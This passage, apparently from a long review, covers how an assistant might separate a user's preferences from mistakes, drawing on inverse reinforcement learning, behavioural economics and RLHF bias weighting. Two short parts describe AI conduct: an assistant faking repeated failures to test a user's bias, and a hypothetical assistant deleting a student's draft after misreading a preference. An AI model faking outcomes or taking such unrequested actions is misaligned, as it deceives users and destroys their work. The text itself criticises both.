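Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because a wrong anchor does no visible harm until something changes. If an assistant assumes that taking money out is worth nothing in itself, it will conclude that Dan has Carol's reward function and offer him the one-year account. When he sensibly turns it down, the assistant will treat his refusal as a mistake.

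Watching people in more than one environment is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Offering Carol and Dan the one-year account is a small version of adding a second environment. Some predictions can be made without determining the rewards, because every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same prediction.

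Machine learning researchers have also tried to learn which part of a reward will carry over to a new environment. Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A system that had learned to imitate the ant's behaviour failed completely, but one that had learned a portable reward developed a new way of crawling. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method holds only under several conditions, including that rewards depend only on the situation, not the action. A dislike of paperwork violates that condition because it attaches to the act of moving the money.

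### False beliefs

All of this takes the person's beliefs as given. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual odds. This is a poor assumption for an assistant looking for errors, because it rules out false beliefs. If a user avoids the 4% account because they wrongly think it locks money away for a year, the assistant will infer that they dislike 4% accounts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travellers' choices, warns that when a model leaves out part of someone's situation, the inferred reward can reflect their constraints and beliefs as well as their preferences.

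Without rational expectations, the same choice can come from different beliefs. Suppose two users refuse the offer because the other bank might fail. One may put the chance at 1% and dread a failure as much as losing $50,000, while the other puts it at 5% and dreads it as much as losing $10,000. To each of them the risk is as bad as losing $500, which is more than the $400 of interest. If the true chance is 1%, only the second user has a false belief, but both refuse. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) explains that ordinary choices can't reveal beliefs unless the analyst assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs. It proposes studying beliefs about a proxy, something the person has no stake in once they know whether the bank has failed, and using those to infer their beliefs about the failure itself.

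Beliefs are easier to infer when the goal is obvious. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers used the direction of their serves to estimate the players' beliefs about their chances. Inferring beliefs and goals together takes more assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) did this for McDonald's and Burger King, competitors deciding how many restaurants to open in the UK. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and a model that assumed accurate beliefs substantially understated the effects of competition. But they needed a variable they could assume affected only part of the model, and reliable estimates of beliefs at two of that variable's values.

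*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who must spend effort to learn about their options. An analyst can in principle recover their starting beliefs, even incorrect ones, but must first work out their utilities, which is much harder when the beliefs are unknown.

### Patience and procrastination

Economists often assume a value for the discount factor too, and it is central to whether the user is procrastinating. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies people who must finish a task before a deadline, when how burdensome it is varies from day to day. Someone who waits may be giving too much weight to today's comfort, which economists call present bias, or may reasonably hope for a quieter day tomorrow.

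Heidhues and Strack assume the analyst knows the exact probability that a person finishes a task on each day, given that they haven't finished already. If this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias and any long-run discount factor, some distribution of daily costs explains the behaviour perfectly. This is true whether people foresee their own procrastination or don't foresee it at all.

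In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is consistent over time, and the other gives everything after today only 80% of its proper weight. For some costs, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

Analysts can estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but the estimate then depends heavily on that shape. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias, whose true weight on the future was therefore 1. An analyst who knew the mean and spread of the payoffs but wrongly assumed a normal distribution would estimate the weight at about 0.82. One who assumed an extreme value distribution, a routine mathematical convenience that economists use to derive the softmax formula, would estimate it at about 0.57, making a patient person look like a serious procrastinator.

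The model doesn't cover a task that keeps paying after it is done, such as moving savings, but it would fit a one-off bonus for switching by the end of the month. The analyst could learn more by finding out each day what the person would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. In Heidhues and Strack's example, the analyst learns almost nothing about present bias from five days of such answers, but can estimate it precisely from 20 days if they already know the long-run discount factor.

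### Beliefs about situations nobody has seen

Beliefs can be consistent with everything that has happened so far without determining the next decision. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assumed that the observer knows the system's goal, and that the system chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its usual environment.

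Bellot and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses between two treatments and starts to see patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. They construct two causal models that match all the earlier data. For the new patients, the two treatments succeed 20% and 80% of the time in one model, and 80% and 40% of the time in the other. The system might hold either model, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

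The system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, but its past behaviour narrows this to between −40 and +80. Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range further. But if the system's information shows only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

The proof does not require the agent to be a machine. A user who has never moved their savings may have untested beliefs about what would happen if they did. The assistant would need to know those beliefs before it could call a refusal to move the money a mistake.

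### A biased user in a good world

So far the user has learned correctly from experience. Biechy and colleagues ask what an assistant can infer when a bias distorts how the user perceives that experience. They model the user's task as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own fixed chance of success, and learns from the results. Before each choice, the user randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a strategy called *Thompson sampling*. The assistant sees which options the user picks but not whether they succeed.

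Biechy and colleagues first consider a *static bias*, which distorts every outcome in the same way whatever the user believes. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option truly succeeds at rate μ, the user perceives the rate

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose a user follows tips from two investment newsletters, which succeed 80% and 40% of the time. With u = 0.5 and v = 0, the user recognizes every failure but mistakes half of the successes for failures, so the newsletters seem to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose newsletters actually succeed 40% and 20% of the time.

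The paper's Theorem 4.3 proves this for any static bias and any number of choices. The two users start with the same beliefs, so each first choice is as likely for one as for the other. Whichever newsletter they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a success. Their updated beliefs therefore have the same distribution, and so do their next choices. Because this repeats at every step, no method based only on their choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing.

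In this case the bias does limited harm, because the better newsletter still looks better. But a user with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 perceives success rates of 40% and 60%, and so prefers the worse newsletter. An unbiased user whose newsletters really succeed 40% and 60% of the time would make the same choices and be right. A helpful assistant should correct the first user and leave the second alone, but it can't tell which of them it is helping.

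Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with up to 800 choices per user. Two standard machine learning classifiers and the best possible statistical rule all identified biased users with 50% accuracy. This confirms the mathematics but isn't separate evidence, since the simulated users were designed to match the theorem.

The result depends on the assistant not seeing the outcomes. In the same simulations, an observer who did see them gradually worked out which users were biased. Interest rates are public, so an assistant advising on savings already has some of the information that the assistant in the theorem lacks. It is in a worse position when the user cares about something it can't look up, such as how well a bank treats its customers.

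### Exposing a bias with deliberate failures

Biechy and colleagues also model *confirmation bias*, in which people overlook evidence against what they already expect. Their simulated users always notice successes but are more likely to miss a failure the more they expect success. In one of their settings, a user who expects an option to succeed 50% of the time notices a quarter of its failures, and one who expects 90% notices only 1%.

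A biased user may choose an inferior option forever if the alternatives don't look too promising at the start, with each unnoticed failure making the next one harder to notice. In a simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on the option they had initially favoured, although it succeeded only 50% of the time and the best one succeeded 80%.

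The paper's remedy relies on the same stubbornness. The assistant makes an option fail repeatedly and watches whether the user gives it up. Suppose the user initially expects a success rate of about 83%, with the confidence of someone who has seen only a few results. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased user expects about 23% and will probably switch. A biased user who saw every failure as a success expects about 95% and stays. The paper proves that this test can tell the two types apart with any chosen accuracy if a biased user is confident enough at the start.

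In one version of the test, the assistant also forces the user to keep choosing the failing option. That version reached 95% accuracy in about 16 rounds. A second version, which makes the option fail only when the user picks it freely, took 27 rounds. The guaranteed upper bound was 260 rounds. Unbiased users experienced an average of 16.1 failures in the first version and 9.6 in the second, because in the second they could stop choosing the failing option. The second version is less reliable, though. With a weaker bias, it didn't reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the forced version needed about 24.

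An appendix reports experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When given only users' choices, it identified biased users with 49% to 51% accuracy. Adding a record of the deliberate failures raised its accuracy to 68% in the forced version and 55% in the gentler one. Its confidence scores separated biased from unbiased users better than its verdicts did, because it set the cutoff between the two groups in the wrong place. At best, a randomly chosen biased user received a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time.

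The researchers also had Qwen3-4B play the user. After a history that led it to expect success 83% of the time, it reported 35% of failures as successes but never reported a success as a failure.

Deliberate failures don't expose every bias. The newsletter reader who misses half of all successes still notices every failure, as an unbiased reader would, so even a long test can't distinguish the two. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would reveal a static bias that makes a user see some failures as successes.

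They tested no human subjects, and their model leaves out habit, strategy and changing goals, which may also influence how people act. They accept that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and they say that assistants should be strictly prohibited from fabricating outcomes. An assistant that faked failed transfers to test its user would also destroy the trust that made its advice useful.

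### Interventions that don't deceive

The simplest honest way for an assistant to test this is to supply a fact and see whether the user's choice changes. It might say that leaving the money costs $400 a year, or that the user can withdraw it from the 4% account at any time. If the user then accepts, the earlier refusals probably came from ignorance or a false belief. If the user still refuses, they may have a good reason, or they may not have taken the fact in. Fincap, summarizing the British savings trials, reports that information about better accounts raised switching from 3% to 6% when it was on the front page of a letter, while a disclosure that wasn't on the front page had no significant effect. The assistant should therefore check that the user has understood the fact before treating a refusal as informed.

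Real records can partly replace fabricated failures as a test for bias. An assistant could show the newsletter reader a complete list of past tips and their results. An unbiased reader would find about as many successes as they remembered. A reader who had missed half the successes would find twice as many as they remembered, and might change their mind about whether the newsletters were worth following. This would expose a bias that fabricated failures can't. It might work less well for confirmation bias, since someone who overlooks failures as they happen may also overlook them in a list.

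The assistant can also change the user's real situation, with their consent. It could fill in the form, which would help show whether paperwork was the obstacle. It could offer to move $100 for a month, so that a user who distrusts the bank can see what happens at little risk. Or it could ask what the user would pay to have the transfer done today. Heidhues and Strack found this kind of evidence useful for separating procrastination from sensible waiting.

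Each of these can mislead if the user is tired of being asked. Someone who accepts the sixth offer may finally understand the interest rate, or may only want the messages to stop. Biechy and colleagues recommend randomized controls for this reason. An assistant could choose at random which offers include the new fact. If people accept those offers more often than offers without it, annoyance alone can't explain the difference. One user will rarely receive enough offers to show this, so the assistant would have to pool results from many users. It couldn't tell from the average why any particular user refused.

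## The models of error that learning systems assume

An experiment across many users can show that ignorance explains some refusals. To interpret one user's refusals, an assistant also needs a model of how that person makes mistakes. Most learning systems use the simplest model, which treats errors as random noise. Researchers have also tried specifying particular biases, learning the biases from data, and assuming only that errors are limited in size. The model the designer picks determines in advance which choices the assistant will treat as errors.

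### Random noise

Boltzmann rationality treats any choice of a worse option as a random slip, so a learner that assumes it interprets a consistent error as a preference. Such a learner can become very confident in a wrong conclusion about what a procrastinator prefers.

Suppose a bank offers the 4% account once a month. The user would gain $400 in interest and finds the paperwork about as bad as losing $230, so accepting is worth $170. But this user gives everything after today half its proper weight. On the day of each offer, interest that feels like $200 doesn't justify $230 of paperwork, and the user declines. Next month's offer always looks attractive, because the paperwork and the interest are then both in the future and both count for half. The user sincerely plans to accept it. (This leaves out the value of being able to accept later.)

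A learner that models errors only as random noise has two possible explanations for the refusals. Either the user wants to move the money and keeps declining by accident, or the user values instant access to the cash at $200 a year, which makes accepting worth −$30. The learner initially gives the first explanation a 95% probability. With β = 0.5 and values in units of $100, as before, a user who would gain $170 declines any one offer with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.85)), or 30%. A user who would lose $30 declines with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.15)), or 54%. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds of the second explanation by about 1.8. After a year of refusals, the learner wrongly gives the second explanation a 98% probability. After two years, the odds in its favor are about 66,000 to one.

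A second learner allows for procrastination as well as slips. It starts with the same 95% confidence that the user wants to move the money, but divides that 95% between the two kinds of error.

| Explanation | Chance of declining each offer | Noise-only learner, before and after 12 refusals | Learner that allows for procrastination, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to move the money, declines by accident | 30% | 95% → 2% | 76% → 0.3% |
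| Wants to move the money, procrastinates | 54% | not considered | 19% → 79% |
| Needs instant access | 54% | 5% → 98% | 5% → 21% |

The second learner reached the right answer, but the refusals didn't help it distinguish procrastination from a need for cash. The odds between those two explanations stayed at 19 to 5 throughout. If the learner had initially assigned procrastination a low probability, it would have ended up as wrong as the first.

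*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the noise model can account for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the first learner could not detect its mistake from the data.

### Named biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for two kinds of error: false beliefs, and plans that people make and later abandon. One of the paper's motivating examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

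The study modeled abandoned plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives an outcome d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. When the choice is a month away, $100 on day 30 feels like $3.23 and $110 on day 31 feels like $3.44, so the same person plans to wait. Some of the simulated people foresaw that they would change their minds, and others didn't.

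The learner received the routes that simulated people took through a small town to find lunch. Someone who sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe and stops at a donut shop on the way has probably given in to temptation. Someone who takes a long detour to the cafe may be avoiding the donut shop because they know they would give in if they passed it. The learner calculated how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise were, given the route.

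In one test, the person ate donuts twice and took the detour to the cafe once. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 volunteers who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe.

Neither figure is far above a coin toss, and the agreement shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Both could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human opinion. The model also assumes that a person's real preference is the undiscounted one. A diner who thinks a donut now is worth more than a healthy week would disagree, and the routes contain no evidence against the diner's view.

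A list of named biases works only if it includes the bias behind the error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

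### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns goals into actions, biases included, and then searched for the goals that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Because any set of goals can fit that behaviour under some way of planning, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the researchers already know the person's goals in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal.

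The tests used 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collected when pursuing the goals the method had inferred. On average, networks that assumed perfect rationality scored 67%, and those that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 80%. Learning the agents' planner from tasks with known goals raised the score to about 90%, and learning it without known goals gave 85% or 86%.

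These comparisons all used neural networks, which only approximate good planning. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, against about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also did better on agents that were short-sighted or overconfident, even though it didn't account for either fault. But when the agent's only fault was Boltzmann noise, its score fell to 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need an approach between learning everything and relying on known biases.

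When no goals were known, the method needed the assumption that people are nearly optimal. The researchers built this in by training the network to imitate a perfect planner before showing it the biased behaviour. Without this first step, the scores fell to between −4% and 3%, because the network could not distinguish an agent that seeks something from one that tries to avoid it and always fails. The method therefore defines an error as a departure from the perfect planner that the network first learned to imitate.

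To apply the version with known goals to the savings example, an assistant would need tasks where it already knew what the user wanted, such as finding the cheapest flight. It would then have to assume that the user puts off bank forms the same way they put off booking flights. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Biases that reveal preferences

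If a learner knows a person's bias, biased behaviour can be more informative about the person's preferences than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a simulated driver changing lanes. A far-sighted driver merges between two other cars whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if they care a lot about speed and merges if they care less, so a learner that knows the driver is short-sighted can infer how much they care about speed.

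The learner in this experiment had to work out which of four possible sets of preferences a driver had. Log loss measured its remaining uncertainty, with a score of 1.386 meaning that it considered all four equally likely. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it scored 0.690, about the same as if it had narrowed the four options to two.

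Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments. For seven of them, inference was better at one or more strengths of the bias than it was with perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

The same study found that a learner that treated a systematic bias as Boltzmann noise could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial opinion. In the savings example, the noise-only learner started out 95% sure of the truth, and observing the user moved it away from that. A learner that knew what kind of bias a person had often did better than one that assumed noise, even when it was wrong about the bias's strength.

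All these people were simulated because, to check an inference about a real person, the researchers would need to know that person's true preferences, which they could learn only by making assumptions about the person's biases. So the study shows how much an assistant could gain from a correct model of its user's biases, but it can't show that any assistant has one.

### Models that are slightly wrong

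No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

When a task has a continuous range of actions, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences are far from the inferred ones. The proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

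The encouraging result excludes such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to preferences, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because they come to like chocolate more. If θ is the list of numbers that describes a person's reward function, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

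Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is the average *KL divergence* between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. A better model of people therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in their inferred preferences.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates improved as its model of the players became more accurate. The researchers could measure the learner's error directly because the game fixed the goal in advance. Nobody can do this for a person's savings, because there is no known goal to compare the estimate with.

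Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They objected that two reward functions can be numerically close but recommend opposite actions, as when one values a transfer at +1 cent and the other at −1 cent. They instead measured whether two reward functions rank policies in the same order. By this standard, a learner can tolerate any error in β, because a wrong β only scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. But even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

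Reward shaping explains why. Suppose an assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and observes Carol from the earlier example. It could infer either her actual reward function or one that also subtracts $900,000 when she moves her money, adds $100,000 in each later year, and adds $1,000,000 when she takes the money out. At a discount factor of 0.9 these sums cancel exactly, so the two reward functions predict the same behaviour. If Carol's discount factor is really 0.91, they no longer cancel, and moving the money for good appears to be worth an extra $111,111, which far outweighs her $400 a year in interest.

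Nobody would believe that Carol has such preferences, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding implausible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. The designer would have to do this without excluding the true reward function. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data identify a single reward function, but Skalse and Abate say this assumption is false in most real cases.

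The encouraging bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues' formula for short-sightedness allows a model error of up to 200 when there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factors are 0.98 and 0.99. By comparison, a model that gave someone's actual choices only a one-in-a-thousand chance would have an error of about 7. The two papers therefore give a designer good reason to improve the model but no general guarantee that the improvement will be enough.

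### Errors that fade with practice

The models so far assume that a person keeps making mistakes in the same way, but some errors disappear as people learn. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers, so their early choices reveal little about their tastes. Hong and colleagues previously simulated such beginners by stopping a program's training early. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can prove about such learners.

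If the person's total regret grows more and more slowly, the observer can do well by predicting that the person's favourite action is whatever they did last time. When there is only one situation, and rewards are scaled so that no single choice can lose more than 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 plus the person's total regret.

A person who stops choosing the alternatives reveals only their favourite option. Boltzmann-rational learners still choose the alternatives occasionally, so an observer can estimate their whole reward function by counting how often they choose each option. The paper only conjectures that some method can also predict these learners' choice probabilities with an average error that shrinks over time.

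These results imply that an assistant should treat a user's early choices as possible errors and later ones as evidence of what the user prefers. That seems right for film tastes, but it would mislead an assistant whose user procrastinates. The procrastinator in the savings example loses $170 with every refusal and never improves. An observer who assumed that regret fades would conclude that the latest refusal shows what the user likes best.

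### Limits on the size of an error

Another approach from 2026 makes no assumption about what kind of mistakes people make. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit, ε, on how much value each person loses by choosing badly. They keep every reward function r that satisfies

best achievable value under r − value of the person's behaviour under r ≤ ε

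When several people share the same goal, only the reward functions that satisfy every person's limit remain. Adding people can only shrink this set.

Suppose an assistant assumes that its user loses at most $100 by refusing the 4% account. Accepting could then be worth $100, $50, zero or −$1,000 to the user. This limit would wrongly exclude the procrastinator, for whom accepting is worth $170. A limit of $200 would include both the procrastinator and the user who needs ready cash, but the assistant still would not know which of them it was serving.

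The method does better when different people make different mistakes. In one simulation, up to 20 people crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each person knew only one. Under the goal the method inferred, the best route appeared to lose 0.389 in value with data from one person and 0.043 with data from 20. With a standard noise-based method, the loss stayed near 0.55 because that method rewarded what most people did, and most people walked past each shortcut. In a second test, five simulated teachers each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the new method preferred a correct solution to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the noise-based method.

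These people all wanted the same thing, but savers want different things, so a system that pooled their choices could treat one saver's need for cash as another's mistake. A reward function that values everything equally also satisfies any limit on error, because no choice loses value. To avoid that solution, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that gives people the greatest advantage over a deliberately poor policy. They acknowledge that nobody may know the right value of ε and treat it as a setting to adjust, so the designer again decides how much error to allow.

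### Giving less weight to biased judgements

Companies that train language models also have to learn from fallible people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann formula for two options. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

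logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Developers normally use the same β for every comparison, which treats all judgements as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgement its own β. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

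β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how abruptly it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts an even chance of either choice whatever the scores are, so the judgement has almost no influence on the reward model. The method ignores a suspect judgement and doesn't reverse it.

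In the experiments the cutoff was much sharper. On the larger dataset, with k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a judgement with D = 0.5 got only 0.05. On the smaller dataset, k was 100 and θ was the median bias score. The method therefore came close to keeping some judgements and discarding the rest.

#### Datasets and results

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to provoke known biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. They excluded stereotyping from CogBias, which left about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. A typical question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first.

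They reduced each question to two answers, one unbiased and one biased, and simulated people who chose the biased answer three times out of four. They trained one model on these choices with a fixed β of 1 and another with the variable β. They also varied the proportion of biased choices on CogBias, with these results on 2,900 test questions:

| Unbiased to biased choices in training | Unbiased answers, fixed β | Unbiased answers, variable β |
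|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model without this training gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. The variable β therefore kept the model from learning the bias and made it less biased than it was before training. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. The training did not significantly change scores on a separate test of truthfulness. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0%.

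The results on BRU were weaker. The variable β gave 49.2% unbiased answers, far above the 9% or 10% from the fixed values but no better than choosing between two answers at random. The improvement over the untrained model was 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

One comparison on BRU showed that the judge has to look at what the person chose. The model gave 9.4% unbiased answers when the researchers set β only by how likely a question was to provoke bias, and 54.6% when they set it by the chosen answer. A correct answer to the Linda question is unusually good evidence, and a method that discounts every answer to that question discards it.

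#### Dependence on the judge

The judge for BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98% of pairs. The judge for CogBias, a much smaller model, did so in 82%, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it tended to score the answers the wrong way round. Compared with a fixed β, training with the variable β raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the smaller model recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time.

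To test sensitivity, Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They measured the ratio between how much the weights favoured the unbiased choice when the judge was right and how much they favoured the biased choice when it was wrong. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12 but stayed above 1, so the weighting still did more good than harm. The test covered only the weights and used only random noise. If a judge consistently mistook one kind of reasonable preference for a bias, averaging over many judgements wouldn't remove the error.

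The datasets couldn't reveal that kind of damage, because every question came with an answer designated as unbiased. On CogBias, the researchers used these answers to correct the judge, to choose k and θ, and then to score the results. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover answers already identified as right, but not that it can separate bias from value where no such answer exists, as with the user who keeps declining the 4% account. If a judge scored that refusal at 0.8 for excessive attachment to the status quo, the refusal's β would fall to 0.05 with the first settings above. It would then count for almost nothing, even if the user was keeping the cash for a sick parent.

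## Signs that a choice was a mistake, and how reliable they are

An assistant can discount mistaken refusals only if it can recognize them, and with savings decisions it has no list of correct answers to check against. Economists have the same problem when they evaluate taxes, defaults and other policies for people who sometimes choose badly. They usually set aside the choices that look unreliable and treat the rest, called the *welfare-relevant domain*, as evidence of what the person values.

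### Setting suspect choices aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by the options available and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that someone choosing for them would ignore. Examples are the order of a list and an arbitrary number the person has just seen. The paper calls one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

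This rule leaves genuine conflicts unresolved. In a later revision of the approach, Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. The analyst concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to this person, without choosing a figure within that range.

The savings example contains such a conflict. If the user declines the blank form and accepts the pre-filled one, and both choices count, neither account is unambiguously better. Moving the money is better if the analyst drops the refusal, and leaving it is better if the analyst drops the acceptance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that removing choices can make their criterion more decisive but never less. An assistant that discards enough choices will therefore always reach a firm conclusion, so it needs a reason for each exclusion that doesn't depend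 on the conclusion it hopes for.

When two of a user's choices conflict, the assistant can sometimes avoid calling either one an error. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish what a person experiences from the conditions under which they choose. A car's color is part of the owner's experience no matter who picks the car, while paperwork is a burden only for the person who fills in the form. If a user declines to open an account when given a blank form, that may be a sensible choice, but it is weak evidence about whether they would want the account if the assistant filled in the form.

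When a choice has to be excluded, Bernheim and Rangel look for evidence that the person misperceived the options because their attention, memory, forecasting or learning failed. Suppose someone picks one option when they hear both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, which makes writing hard to read, we should trust the choice they made after hearing both descriptions. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and is contradicted by the person's choices in other situations. They also allow analysts to exclude a choice provisionally, without hard evidence, as long as others can put it back and see whether the conclusion changes.

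Asking people in advance which of their conflicting choices should count doesn't show that a plan deserves more weight than what they later do. Suppose someone plans on Monday to do paperwork on Friday, and then doesn't do it. If asked before Friday, they would have answered while the paperwork was still in the future, just as it was when they made the plan.

Many definitions of a mistake are circular. Analysts call a choice mistaken when it conflicts with the person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken. Bernheim's revision deals with this by requiring that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and that they would choose a different available option if they understood.

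Suppose Norma can choose a yellow box of pears or a red box of apples, and she picks the yellow one because she falsely remembers seeing bananas in it. Her false memory makes the choice suspect, but it is a mistake only if she would rather have apples than pears. Neither condition requires a true preference, which Bernheim doubts exists.

Bernheim is also wary of explaining choices by a bias that is always present. If Norman never orders salad, an economist could claim that he prefers it but that habit always stops him. Bernheim would reject this claim unless Norman did order salad in some setting. By the same standard, an assistant that suspects procrastination should be able to name conditions under which the user would accept the 4% account, such as the pre-filled form. If the user declines regardless of the form, timing or wording, the assistant has little basis for attributing the choice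 to procrastination.

### Bets that expose false beliefs

We can sometimes identify a mistake from behaviour if we make modest assumptions about what people want. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, illustrate this with a fair coin. A correct bet on heads has a 55% chance of winning $1, while a correct bet on tails has a 45% chance. Suppose someone sees six heads in a row and then bets on tails. If we assume that they value a dollar equally however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is more likely, which is false.

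Knowing about the false belief also helps us infer someone's preferences. After six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since they think tails is more likely, they evidently prefer blueberries. An economist who assumed that they had no false beliefs and just enjoyed betting on changes could not tell from this request which berry they prefer.

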